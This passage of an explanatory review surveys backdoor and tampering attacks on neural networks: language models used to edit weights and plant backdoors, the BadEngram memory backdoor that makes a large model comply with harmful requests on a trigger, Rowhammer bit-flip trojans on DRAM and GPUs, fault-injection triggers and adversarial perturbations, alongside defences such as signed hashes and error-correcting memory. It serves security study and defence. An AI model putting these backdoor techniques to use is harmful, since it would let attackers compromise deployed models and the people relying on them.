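Poisoned fine-tuning changed more than 90 percent of the weights in every case, but changing fewer weights doesn't necessarily do less damage. All five editors succeeded on the digit classifier, changing between 6 and 8,475 weights with no measured loss of accuracy. Four succeeded on ResNet-18. Of those, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest weights but did the most damage, lowering accuracy to 69.5 percent and making the network give the attacker's label to 24 percent of clean images from other classes.

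Only Astra succeeded on Qwen, which made it the only editor to succeed on all three targets. The other four editors had success rates of 0.9 to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.9 percent before editing, and two of them reduced accuracy to 81 and 76 percent. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this ability, also found that models lack the precision to repair networks reliably without damaging them.

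Adding a backdoor may be easier than most tasks for a language model that edits weights, because a backdoor is a simple rule and the editor can add it to a network that already classifies digits. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra writes networks well when it can translate a simple program into weights, but the digit classifiers it wrote from scratch averaged only 50 percent accuracy.

Wang, Lu and Li had no complete record of failed or refused requests, so their results don't show how often an attempt succeeds. They also didn't measure how much computation the editors used. The attacker doesn't need to train the target, but does need access to a very capable model that someone else has paid to train.

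### Changing only a model's memory

Some recent language models have a separate memory component. It looks up short sequences of words in a large table and adds what it finds to the model's calculations. A gate, which depends on the context, controls how much it adds. In simplified form, the addition is

$$\Delta h = \alpha\, W e$$

where $e$ is the table entry, $W$ is a set of weights that transforms it, and $\alpha$ is the gate, a number between 0 and 1.

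In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor entirely inside this component. Unlike the edits above, their attack trains the weights it changes, but the rest of the model stays frozen. In a small test model with 14.2 million parameters, the attack succeeded 96.6 percent of the time, and the backdoor fired on 0.1 percent of matching inputs without the trigger. Closing the gates where the trigger appeared cut the success rate to 0.3 percent. Copying the memory's outputs into a clean model brought the rate back to 96.6 percent, which confirms that the memory carried the backdoor.

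They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters, by training 0.019 percent of them. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. On two standard sets of such requests, it complied with 47.8 and 64.0 percent when the trigger was present, and with 0.9 and 0 percent when it was absent. A different trigger raised the 47.8 percent to 67.0 percent. The model trained on the second set answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

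### What each attack needs

| Attack | Data | Computation | Attack success | Clean accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 50 to 250 images | Minutes to an hour | At least 96% | Up to about 3 points |
| Data-free | None | Under a second | 100% | 0.02 to 2.7 points |
| BadEdit | 15 texts | 2 to 6 minutes | Above 99% on film reviews and news | About 0.1 points or less on film reviews |
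| Astra as editor | None | Not measured | 100% | 0 to 1.4 points |
| BadEngram, large model | 50 harmful requests per test set, plus prompts without the trigger | Training of 0.019% of the weights | 48 to 67% | 3 points on 100 questions |

These figures come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the attacks.

### The price is write access

All five attacks require someone to change the stored weights before a program loads them. Hong and colleagues describe three people who could do this: a contractor who trains a model for a customer, someone who downloads a public model and republishes an altered copy, and an employee with access to the company's files. An outsider might also break into a model store or the system that prepares files for release. Someone who can only send queries to a model can't carry out any of these attacks.

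Fogel and colleagues' BadEngram attack on the large model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, needed the same kind of access as any other edit, because the memory's weights are in the same set of files as the model's other weights. They argue that BadEngram needs less access than other attacks because some operators may store the memory separately and protect it less carefully. That could be true where the memory is stored separately.

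An attacker with this access may save little by avoiding a training run, since poisoned fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model can take about a minute by the earlier estimate. Editing helps more when the attacker has no suitable data, lacks the hardware for fine-tuning, or wants to leave most weights unchanged. It doesn't help an attacker who can publish poisoned web pages but can't access the model's file.

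### Checking the stored weights

Even if an edit is hard to notice in the model's behaviour, the owner can easily detect it by keeping a trusted record of the file's hash from when the model was approved and checking the file against it each time a program loads it.

The owner must also protect the recorded hash, because an attacker who can replace both it and the file will pass the check. Digitally signing the hash helps. Fogel and colleagues built a checker that uses a signed list of hashes, one for every file in the model, and rejects missing, added or altered files. In their test, it accepted the original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rejected the attacked copy.

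The list has to cover everything the model loads. BadEngram leaves the main part of the model unchanged. The attack on Qwen also left the memory table unchanged and altered weights in the small set that connects the two, so checking either part alone would not have detected it.

Comparing a suspect file with a trusted copy also shows where they differ. The clean and attacked Qwen files differed in exactly the six groups of weights that the attack had trained. The owner can then restore the trusted copy without finding the trigger or editing the weights again to remove the backdoor.

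Ordinary malware scanners are less useful for this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that they are a first line of defence against malicious code, but that a backdoor in the weights involves no such code. A signed list also doesn't protect a model if an attacker steals the signing key or changes the weights after the check.

### When no trusted copy exists

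A customer may never have had a clean version of a model if they hired a contractor to train it, if the original publisher is the attacker, or if someone altered the model before the publisher signed it.

A trusted copy of an earlier version may not help find an edit either. In Wang, Lu and Li's experiments, ordinary clean fine-tuning changed more than 99.99 percent of a Qwen model's weights. If a supplier fine-tunes a public model and then edits 0.02 percent of the weights, a comparison with the public original will show differences almost everywhere. Only a comparison with the supplier's own fine-tuned copy from before the edit would isolate the change.

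Without such a copy, the owner has to inspect the weights or test the model's behaviour. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to pick out tampered language models from their weights alone. It identified a small model poisoned during training in all 10 attempts, and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

Some edits may be undetectable even with better tools. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved under a standard assumption about hard computational problems that no efficient inspection can reliably distinguish certain edited image classifiers from clean ones. Their edits lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points. An earlier theoretical paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), concluded that users must assume any classifier from an untrusted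 trainer could contain a backdoor.

Hong and colleagues compare the problem to finding every possible backdoor in a compiled program, which no automatic tool can do. They suggest that a contractor should instead prove mathematically that it trained the model exactly as the customer specified. Such proofs were not practical when they wrote, partly because repeating the same training run can give slightly different weights. A proof would also not detect poisoning in data that the customer supplied.

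## Can weights be changed in memory while the model runs?

An attacker who can run a program on the same computer as a model can sometimes change the model's weights in memory, and changing a few bits can be enough to create a backdoor. The stored file stays intact, so checking its hash doesn't detect the change. However, the most impressive results assume that the attacker can flip exactly the intended bits, and the same attacks are much less effective on real memory chips.

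### How one row of memory disturbs the next

To run a model, a program copies the weights from the stored file into the computer's main memory, or DRAM. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the hardware must restore it, typically every 64 milliseconds.

The cells lie in rows, and the computer has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. Each activation makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge slightly faster. If a program activates one row often enough before the next refresh, a nearby cell can lose enough charge to flip its bit. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer. A charge represents 1 in some cells and 0 in others, so a vulnerable cell usually flips in only one direction.

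*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of activations needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the newer DDR4. At about 45 nanoseconds each, 10,000 activations take less than half a millisecond, so they fit easily between refreshes.

The operating system stops programs from writing to each other's memory, but neighbouring rows of memory can belong to different programs. The attacker's program can therefore change the victim's weights just by reading its own data. The model then uses the altered weights until the victim's program reloads the weights file.

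### Why the position of the bit matters

Many models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, which the program multiplies by a step size $\Delta$. If $b_7$ is the highest bit and $b_0$ the lowest, the weight is

$$w = \Delta\Big(-128\,b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i\, b_i\Big)$$

The number 5 has the bits 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4, but flipping the highest gives −128 + 5 = −123. A single flip moves the weight by at most 128 steps, which is about the size of the largest weight in the layer.

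A 32-bit floating-point weight has a sign bit $s$, an 8-bit exponent $E$ and a fraction $m$ between 0 and 1:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1+m)$$

Here one flip can do far more, because the exponent sets the power of two:

| Original number | Bit that flips | New number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (8-bit) | Lowest | 4 |
| 5 (8-bit) | Highest | −123 |
| 0.75 (floating-point) | Highest bit of the fraction | 0.5 |
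| 0.75 (floating-point) | Sign | −0.75 |
| 0.75 (floating-point) | Lowest bit of the exponent | 1.5 |
| 0.75 (floating-point) | Highest bit of the exponent | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Lin and colleagues tested this difference on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU). They caused eight bit flips in its memory and used four of them against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. Two of the flips changed the highest exponent bit, multiplying a weight by 65,536. In the worst of 50 attempts with each of these flips, accuracy fell to about 0.1 percent or less in every classifier, including ResNet-50, which had been 80.3 percent accurate. The other two flips changed a bit in the fraction, and no classifier lost more than 0.08 percentage points.

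### From 84 flips to one

GPUHammer destroys the model's accuracy but plants no backdoor. For a backdoor, the altered weight must matter only when the trigger is present.

Suppose a weight in the cat and dog classifier multiplies a feature $x$ of the photograph and adds the result to the score for "dog". Flipping one exponent bit can raise that weight from 0.1 to 1.6, which adds $1.5x$ to the score. If $x$ is 0.2 on an ordinary cat photograph, the flip adds only 0.3, and the label probably stays the same. If the attacker designs a trigger that raises $x$ to 10, the flip adds 15 and the label becomes "dog". Flipping the highest exponent bit instead would add about 7 × 10³⁶ to the score even for the ordinary photograph.

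In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) introduced the first backdoor of this kind, the Targeted Bit Trojan. They found the features that most affect the attacker's target class, designed a trigger that makes those features large, and adjusted the last layer's weights so that the model assigns inputs with the trigger to that class. The bits that differed between the old and new weights were the ones to flip. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, flipping 84 of 88 million bits gave an attack success rate of 92 percent. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9 percent to 91.68 percent or lower, depending on the target class.

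Later attacks needed fewer flips. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, report that an attack called ProFlip needed 12. They attribute both this figure and the figure of 84 to ResNet-20, but that network has only about 270,000 weights, far too few for 88 million bits. Another attack, HPT, flipped 10 of 88 million bits in an ImageNet network. Its trigger is also harder to notice, according to Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*.

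In 2025, two attacks cut the number of bit flips needed to one. OneFlip, from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), works on models with 32-bit floating-point weights. Across four image datasets and several kinds of network, its attack success rate averaged 99.6 percent and its clean accuracy loss averaged 0.06 percent. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) presents SOLEFLIP, which had an average success rate of 98.9 percent and an average accuracy loss of 0.0 percent.

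OneFlip works much like the toy example. Li, Meng and colleagues avoid flipping the highest exponent bit, because that breaks the model, and the fraction bits, because that changes the weight too little. Their rule for choosing the bit always leaves the altered weight between 1 and 2. They then design the trigger to suit that weight, because a trigger chosen in advance might not activate it. This means the attacker can't use just any convenient object as the trigger, which BadNets allows.

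### What real memory chips do

An attacker can flip a particular bit only if it sits in a vulnerable cell. Roy and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.05 percent of cells are vulnerable. Computers manage memory in blocks called pages, usually of 32,768 bits, so an average page would have about 16 vulnerable cells.

Reducing the attack to one bit flip makes a large practical difference. For one chosen bit, a given memory page has a 1 in 2,000 chance of having a vulnerable cell in the right place, or about 1 in 4,000 if the cell must also flip in the right direction. Roy and colleagues examined about 262,000 pages on each of three DDR4 memory modules. If vulnerable cells were spread evenly, about 65 pages per module would suit a one-flip attack. If the attack needed two particular flips in the same page, the expected number would be 0.02.

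But the other vulnerable cells in the page can flip too. In Roy and colleagues' tests of 8-bit models, each attacked page had between 4 and 20 flips on average. An attacker who intends one flip may cause several others, and with floating-point weights any of them might change an exponent.

The modules also differed greatly. The share of pages with at least one vulnerable cell was 7.1 percent on module A, 36.7 percent on B and 60.9 percent on C. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on all three, using CIFAR-10, and compared it with ROBBIN, their own attack. ROBBIN counts every flip that a page will produce as part of the backdoor, and uses only combinations that make the trigger work without lowering clean accuracy too far. These are results for 32-bit models:

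| Attack | Network | Module | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip | ResNet-20 | B | 90.2 → 77.7% | 83.2% |
| OneFlip | ResNet-20 | C | 90.2 → 64.2% | 66.7% |
| OneFlip | VGG-16 | A | 93.3 → 75.2% | 77.3% |
| OneFlip | VGG-16 | B | 93.3 → 52.5% | 85.6% |
| OneFlip | VGG-16 | C | 93.3 → 66.7% | 70.1% |
| ROBBIN | ResNet-20 | All three | 90.2 → about 85% | About 90% |
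| ROBBIN | VGG-16 | All three | 93.3 → above 85% | Above 90% |

OneFlip worked well on ResNet-20 only with module A, which had the fewest vulnerable pages. An owner would almost certainly notice a drop in accuracy from 93 to 52 percent.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. Roy and colleagues disturbed the memory long enough for almost every vulnerable cell to flip predictably, which suits an attack that uses all the flips. A shorter disturbance causes fewer flips but makes them harder to predict. The researchers also gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same place, which OneFlip might not otherwise use.

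With 8-bit weights, ROBBIN lowered ResNet-20's accuracy from 90.7 to 85.4 percent on average, and VGG-16's from 93.6 to about 91.4 percent. Without these baselines, the abstract's summary of close to 90 percent success with accuracy above 83 percent makes the attack look better than it is. ResNet-20's five-point drop is larger than most poisoned backdoors caused in the experiments described earlier.

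Part of ROBBIN's success also comes from the trigger alone, a computed patch that covers about a tenth of the image. When Roy and colleagues added the patch to images, an unaltered ResNet-20 gave the attacker's label to 62 percent of them with 8-bit weights and 49 percent with 32-bit weights. With the flips on module B, the figures rose to 95 and 90 percent. The flips therefore added 33 and 41 points, and the rest came from the patch acting as an ordinary adversarial example. Any attack that computes its trigger from the victim's weights needs this comparison, because its success rate may otherwise be a poor measure of what the flips did.

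### Models that run on a graphics processor

In many laptops and small devices, the main processor and a built-in graphics processor share the same memory. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, showed that a program on the main processor can plant a backdoor in a model that runs on the graphics processor. They tested three networks on one Intel computer, using CIFAR-10:

| Network | Weights | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success |
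|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8-bit | 70 | 90.5 → 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 319 | 92.0 → 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9 → 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 32-bit | 359 | 91.3 → 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | 32-bit | 496 | 93.3 → 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1 → 85.1% | 88.7% |

The average accuracy loss was 6.1 points. The number of flips is also far above one because, as in ROBBIN, it includes every flip in the pages the attack uses. BridgeHammer doesn't independently confirm ROBBIN's success rates, because the two papers share authors and a backdoor design method, and their figures for the 8-bit ResNet-50 are identical.

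BridgeHammer also assumes that the attacker can follow the victim program's progress and pause it at two particular moments. On an ordinary Linux system, one user can't pause another user's program without special permission. An attacker who has that permission may have easier ways to interfere with the model.

Large models usually run on separate graphics cards with their own memory. Lin and colleagues found their eight flips on one such card, the A6000, but none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. Other researchers soon caused many more. Schneier (2026) reports in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that an attack called GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000. It corrupted the tables that control access to the card's memory, which gave the attacker full control of the host computer. Another attack, on the A6000, also gave full control, even when the host restricted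 which parts of the host's memory the card could reach. An attacker with that much control can plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without flipping bits in them.

### Breaking a model without knowing its weights

All the backdoor attacks above require the attacker to know the model's weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker who only wants to ruin a model doesn't need to know them.

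Models with 8-bit weights usually keep a few other parameters at higher precision, such as the constants a layer adds to its results. Flipping the highest bit changes a 32-bit whole number by about two billion steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit weight. In ResNet-18, a random flip in one of these high-precision parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, while the median drop for an 8-bit weight was zero. Because 8-bit weights make up as much as 99.8 percent of the parameter bits in such image models, tests that flip bits at random make the models seem safer than they are.

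The CoarseHammer attack can use any bit flip in the high-precision parameters. The attacker needs to know the model's structure but not its weights, and needs no test data. On a real computer, the attack brought the median accuracy of ten models close to random guessing. Four of them were language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. ResNet-50 did best, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1 to 13.4 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for guessing.

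Fine-tuning the model during the attack didn't protect it reliably. Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned six image and audio classifiers for 50 epochs while flipping up to four bits per epoch. In every run, four of the six dropped to the accuracy of random guessing. The mean accuracies of the other two, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, fell from over 94 percent to 16.4 and 24.6 percent.

CoarseHammer plants no backdoor, probably because it is imprecise. Almost any large error in a sensitive place will ruin a model, but a backdoor needs an error that matters only for one kind of input. To find such an error, the attacker needs to know what the weights do.

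### Using a fault as the trigger

In all the attacks described so far, a hardware fault changes stored numbers. Hommes and colleagues instead used a fault to trigger a backdoor already in the model. In their attack, LATCH, the attacker first trains the backdoor into the model, for example at a supplier. The trigger is an unusual pattern in the numbers one layer passes to the next, and normal inputs don't produce it.

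While the model is in use, the attacker sends an electromagnetic pulse at the chip or briefly disturbs its power supply. If timed correctly, the fault changes the result of a particular instruction, which produces the pattern and makes the model give the attacker's label. The attack works on an unaltered chip, whereas HAMLOCK relies on malicious circuits. Hommes and colleagues demonstrated it on a common microcontroller, with classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

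The photograph contains no trigger, so a defender cannot detect the attack by inspecting inputs. LATCH evaded several existing backdoor detectors, most of which look for a trigger in the input. The researchers could adapt such detectors to find LATCH only by making strong assumptions about the kind of fault. However, the attacker needs access twice, first to the model's training and later to the device. Such access is more plausible for a camera on a street than for a server in a guarded building.

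### What the attack costs

Bit flips avoid the need to poison a training run, but the attacker still needs several things.

One possible route is a program running on the same machine as the model. Cloud companies sometimes let several customers share a computer or graphics card, so an attacker might rent space on the one that runs the model.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker also needs to know the model's weights and usually needs some sample data. Li, Meng and colleagues assume that an attacker using OneFlip knows all the weights and has a small set of ordinary inputs. Rakin and colleagues used 128 test images for CIFAR-10. Assuming the attacker knows the weights is realistic if the victim uses a public model, but much less so if the company has never released the model.

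The attacker must then use a separate copy of the model to work out which bits to flip. This takes little computation if a simple rule picks out one weight, but ROBBIN has to test many combinations. For the 32-bit ResNet-20, it used 33 to 46 pages of weights and tested up to 20 options for each. If each test measured both clean accuracy and attack success on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the search would take about as much computation as 90 to 120 epochs of training, which is a full training run for many small networks. An attacker could reduce this by testing on fewer images.

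The result is also temporary, because loading the file again restores the original weights and the attacker has to start over. Roy and colleagues therefore consider the attack most relevant to services that keep a model loaded for a long time. Each memory module has its own pattern of vulnerable cells, so the attacker must also study every machine separately. If a company spreads its traffic evenly over 100 servers, a backdoor on one of them affects only 1 percent of the queries, whereas a backdoor from poisoned data would be on all 100.

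The temporary change helps the attacker in one way, because the evidence disappears with it. An investigator who loads the model from disk will inspect a clean copy.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. In a common design, at least four bits must flip to turn one valid combination of data and check bits into another. After one flip, the original is still the closest valid combination, so the hardware can restore it. After two, the group may be equally far from two valid combinations, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. After three, a different valid combination may be closest, and the hardware then changes the data to match it without warning.

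Lin and colleagues found that turning on error correction stopped their attack on the A6000. Error correction used 6.5 percent of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent.

In August 2026, a team including Lin, Qu and Saileshwar published GPUThor, an attack that defeats this protection. The attack causes 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards, The Next Web reported in *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026). With error correction on, the researchers recorded 387 double errors that the hardware detected but couldn't fix, and two triple errors that it silently changed to the wrong value. They could force an A6000 to reset every two hours, and they took control of the host computer on four types of card.

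Error correction still seems to make a backdoor much harder to plant, because only two of the 389 errors went undetected and a backdoor needs undetected errors in particular places. Crashing the card is easier because any double error may be enough.

According to OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA advises operators not to rely on error correction alone. It also recommends restricting which parts of the host's memory a graphics card can reach, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors, and reviewing which users share a card. Restricting access to host memory can block or limit a takeover of the computer, but one of the attacks that Schneier describes succeeded with this restriction turned on.

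Giving each customer a separate graphics card removes the shared memory that the attacker needs, but it costs more and doesn't help if the customer runs a malicious program on that card.

### Refreshing the rows at risk

Most DDR4 memory has a protection called Target Row Refresh, which tracks rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours before the bits can flip. But the hardware can track only a limited number of rows and doesn't monitor them all the time, so researchers have repeatedly found patterns of activity that get past it. The three modules that Roy and colleagues attacked were ordinary DDR4.

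A newer design, Per Row Activation Counting, keeps a count for every row, so the attacker has no untracked rows to use. It is part of the DDR5 standard, but in 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that had adopted it. According to GPUThor, a complete fix for graphics cards needs either this kind of protection or stronger error correction, and both require new hardware.

Protection can also slow down computers that no one is attacking. In October 2026, Antipov reported in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense") that AMD had slowed DDR5 memory to guard against a hypothetical attack, and that users had noticed the slowdown although no real attacks were known.

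### Protecting the loaded weights

If an owner knows which memory pages are vulnerable, the operating system can avoid storing weights there. Roy and colleagues tried this with ResNet-20 on module B. Clean accuracy returned to 91 percent, and the attack success rate fell to the level of the trigger alone. Avoiding every vulnerable page would leave 7.1 percent of pages unused on module A and 60.9 percent on module C. Avoiding only the worst pages would leave fewer unused, but no one has tested whether an attacker could adapt to it.

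An owner can also check the weights after the program has loaded them. Wang, Roy and Fei computed a hash of the weights in memory just before the model's first answer and compared it with a trusted value. Unlike a check of the stored file, this detects the flips that BridgeHammer causes. The check took 2.4 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 206 milliseconds for the 8-bit ResNet-50, which has 24.3 megabytes of weights.

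At that speed, checking a language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights would take about two minutes. That might be acceptable once, when the model loads, but not before every answer. A single check can't detect a flip that happens later, so the owner would have to repeat the check on a schedule, and the model could still give wrong answers in between. Reloading the weights regularly also limits how long a backdoor lasts.

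Some defences change the model so that it tolerates errors. One limits how large the numbers inside the network can get, but it made no difference to CoarseHammer because models with 8-bit weights already have nearly the same limits. Another, Aegis, lets the network answer from a randomly chosen layer, so that an error in one layer affects only some of the answers. With Aegis, CoarseHammer still needed a median of only six flips, up from four, to reduce ResNet-18 to guessing, because the parameters it alters feed into nearly all the possible answers.

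## Can a fixed model be attacked through its inputs alone?

An attacker can make a fixed model give wrong answers by changing only its inputs. With an image classifier, the attacker searches for an input that the model already gets wrong. With a language model, the attacker can also add text to the material the model reads, and that text can act as a temporary backdoor.

### Changing the input instead of the weights

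Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, wrote adversarial examples and poisoning as two versions of one problem. Let $\ell$ measure how far the model's answer is from the label $t$ that the attacker wants. In simplified form, the two attacks are

$$x_* = \arg\min_{x \text{ near } x_0} \ell(x, t; \theta_0) \qquad \theta_* = \arg\min_{\theta \text{ near } \theta_0} \ell(x_0, t; \theta)$$

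On the left, the attacker looks for a changed input $x$ that still looks like the original, $x_0$, while the weights stay at $\theta_0$. On the right, the input stays at $x_0$ and the attacker looks for changed weights $\theta$ with which the model still behaves normally on other inputs.

For example, a linear classifier might use two features, where $x_1$ measures how dog-like a photograph is and $x_2$ how cat-like. It computes $x_1 - 2x_2$ and answers "dog" if the result is positive. A cat at (1, 0.8) scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. If an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.25, raising the first and lowering the second by that amount gives (1.25, 0.55), which scores 1.25 − 1.1 = 0.15, so the answer becomes "dog". Raising both by 0.25 would lower the score to −0.85.

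For any linear classifier with weights $w$, a change $\eta$ to the input adds $w \cdot \eta$ to the score. If no feature can change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w) \qquad w\cdot\eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The sum grows with the number of features. With 10,000 pixels and weights of size 0.01, this change adds $100\varepsilon$ to the score, while changes with random signs typically move it by about $\varepsilon$. A change too faint for people to notice can therefore flip the label.

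*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) extended the idea to neural networks by replacing the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. One such step per image made one type of network misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation generally accepted. But measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that networks behave less linearly in the attack's direction than in random ones. The linear explanation is therefore incomplete, although the attack built on it works.

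Since the weights don't change, the model gives the same answer as before on every input the attacker leaves alone. It loses no accuracy on clean inputs, and checking the stored file or the weights in memory won't reveal the attack.

### One change for almost any image

An ordinary adversarial example works on one image, so the attacker has to repeat the search for the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$ that would work on most images:

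$$\lVert v\rVert \le \xi \qquad \Pr[f(x+v) \ne f(x)] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\xi$ limits the size of the change, and $\delta$ is the share of images that may keep their label. The search goes through a set of images one at a time. If $v$ doesn't change an image's label, the search adds to $v$ the smallest extra change that does, then trims $v$ if its size exceeds $\xi$.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to find a pattern for each of six networks, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale that runs to 255. When they added each pattern to 50,000 other images, it changed the network's label on 77.8 to 93.7 percent of them, depending on the network. For one of the networks, a pattern found with only 500 images still changed the label more than 30 percent of the time.

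An attacker can add such a pattern to any image, as with a backdoor trigger, but has far less control over the pattern and its effect. A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger, such as the Post-it note in BadNets, whereas here the model's weights determine which patterns work. In these tests the weights also determined the resulting labels, and most altered images received one of a few "dominant labels" that the researchers hadn't chosen. An attacker can search for a pattern that produces a chosen label, but the pattern still has to suit the model.

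### What the search costs

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute its gradients. Without the weights, the attacker can send the model many queries and adjust the input based on its outputs, or compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested patterns computed on each of their six networks against the other five, the patterns changed 39.2 to 74.0 percent of labels. Patterns computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on every other network.

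The attack may also stop working when the owner releases a new version of the model. One pattern changed 93.7 percent of labels on the network it was made for, but only 48.4 percent on another. The drop could be smaller between two versions of the same model, since they may be more alike than those two networks, but the attacker may still have to search for a new pattern. A backdoor in the weights can carry over if the owner trains the new version from the old one.

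### Changing the input and the model together

A backdoor attack uses both routes, since the attacker changes the model first and the input later. Pang and colleagues studied what happens when the attacker plans the two changes together:

$$\min_{x,\,\theta}\ \ell(x;\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\theta)$$

The term $\ell_f$ measures how much the input changes, and $\ell_s$ measures how many other inputs get a different label. The constants $\lambda$ and $\nu$ set how much weight the attacker gives each term. The method alternates between optimizing the input with the model fixed and retraining the model with the input fixed.

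The tests used 1,000 images from each of four datasets. On traffic signs, a combined attack that changed the input only 5 percent as much as an input-only attack did over 48 percent less damage to other inputs than a model-only attack. On CIFAR-10, a combined attack that did 10 percent as much damage as a model-only attack needed 37 percent less input change than an input-only attack. On photographs of skin conditions, attacks were limited to 20 percent of that input change and 20 percent of that damage. Within those limits, changing only the input gave an average confidence of about 25 percent in the attacker's label, changing only the model gave about 40 percent, and changing both gave more than 80 percent.

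Their explanation is geometric. To mislabel one input, the attacker makes the boundary between two classes bulge until it includes that input. Any other input inside the bulge changes label too. If the attacker also moves the input towards the boundary, the bulge can be shallower, and in many dimensions its volume shrinks much faster than its height. For a shallow spherical bulge of height $h$ in $d$ dimensions, the volume is roughly proportional to $h^{(d+1)/2}$. In 50 dimensions, moving the input 5 percent of the way to the boundary leaves only about 27 percent of the volume. Real boundaries aren't spherical, so this number is only illustrative.

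On traffic signs, changing only the model lowered average accuracy by just 0.27 points, so halving that loss makes little difference. Changing both the model and the input helps more with evading defences. Against skin-condition models retrained to resist adversarial examples, ordinary adversarial examples succeeded less than 40 percent of the time. The joint attack succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time with an input change 30 times smaller. However, the attacker has to alter the model before its owner uses it, so this method can't be used against a clean model that is already fixed.

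### Giving a model a second task

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, describe an attack on deployed classifiers that they call a backdoor, although it leaves the classifier unchanged. The attacker writes a wrapper program that applies a fixed pattern of changes to each image, sends the altered image to the classifier and reinterprets the label that comes back. An evolutionary search finds the pattern by making random variations and keeping those that work best.

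The first target was a classifier for handwritten digits, which the attack used to tell the letters A and B apart. The wrapper converted the output "4" to A and "8" to B, and was right on 96.45 percent of 2,000 new letters. The second target was a publicly available filter that labels images as normal or indecent. The attack used it to guess whether the person in a photograph was black or white, and was right 73, 84 and 86 percent of the time in three runs. For gender and for age above or below 25, accuracy was only 64 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

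The attack depends on information that the model learned in training but didn't need for its task. In all 12 runs on the ethnicity task, the search ended with white faces mapped to "indecent". Cerreta and Costa suggest this may reflect a bias in the filter's training data, but say the result isn't enough to prove one.

Each search needed up to 26 million queries. The researchers ran the filter on their own computer, where a search took about five hours. If an online service allowed only 10,000 queries a day, 26 million would take about seven years, unless the attacker used many accounts. The search starts from a map of the image regions that matter most to the classifier. The method they cite for making this map uses gradients, which an attacker who can only send queries can't compute directly.

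### Is "backdoor" the right word?

"Repurposing" would be a more accurate name for the wrapper than "backdoor". No one planted anything in the classifier, and its other users aren't affected. The attacker also needs thousands of labelled faces to find the pattern, and could have trained a separate classifier on them. The main harm is that the owner's system does work the owner never agreed to and might be blamed for.

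The word "backdoor" fits better when the attacker's change stays in the input and waits for a trigger. *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an early attack of this kind, AnyDoor, against models that answer questions about images. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to every image, for example by sticking it on a robot's camera. The model is meant to answer normally until a question contains a chosen word, and then give the attacker's reply. The pattern depends on the model, but the attacker can choose any word and change it later by computing a new pattern.

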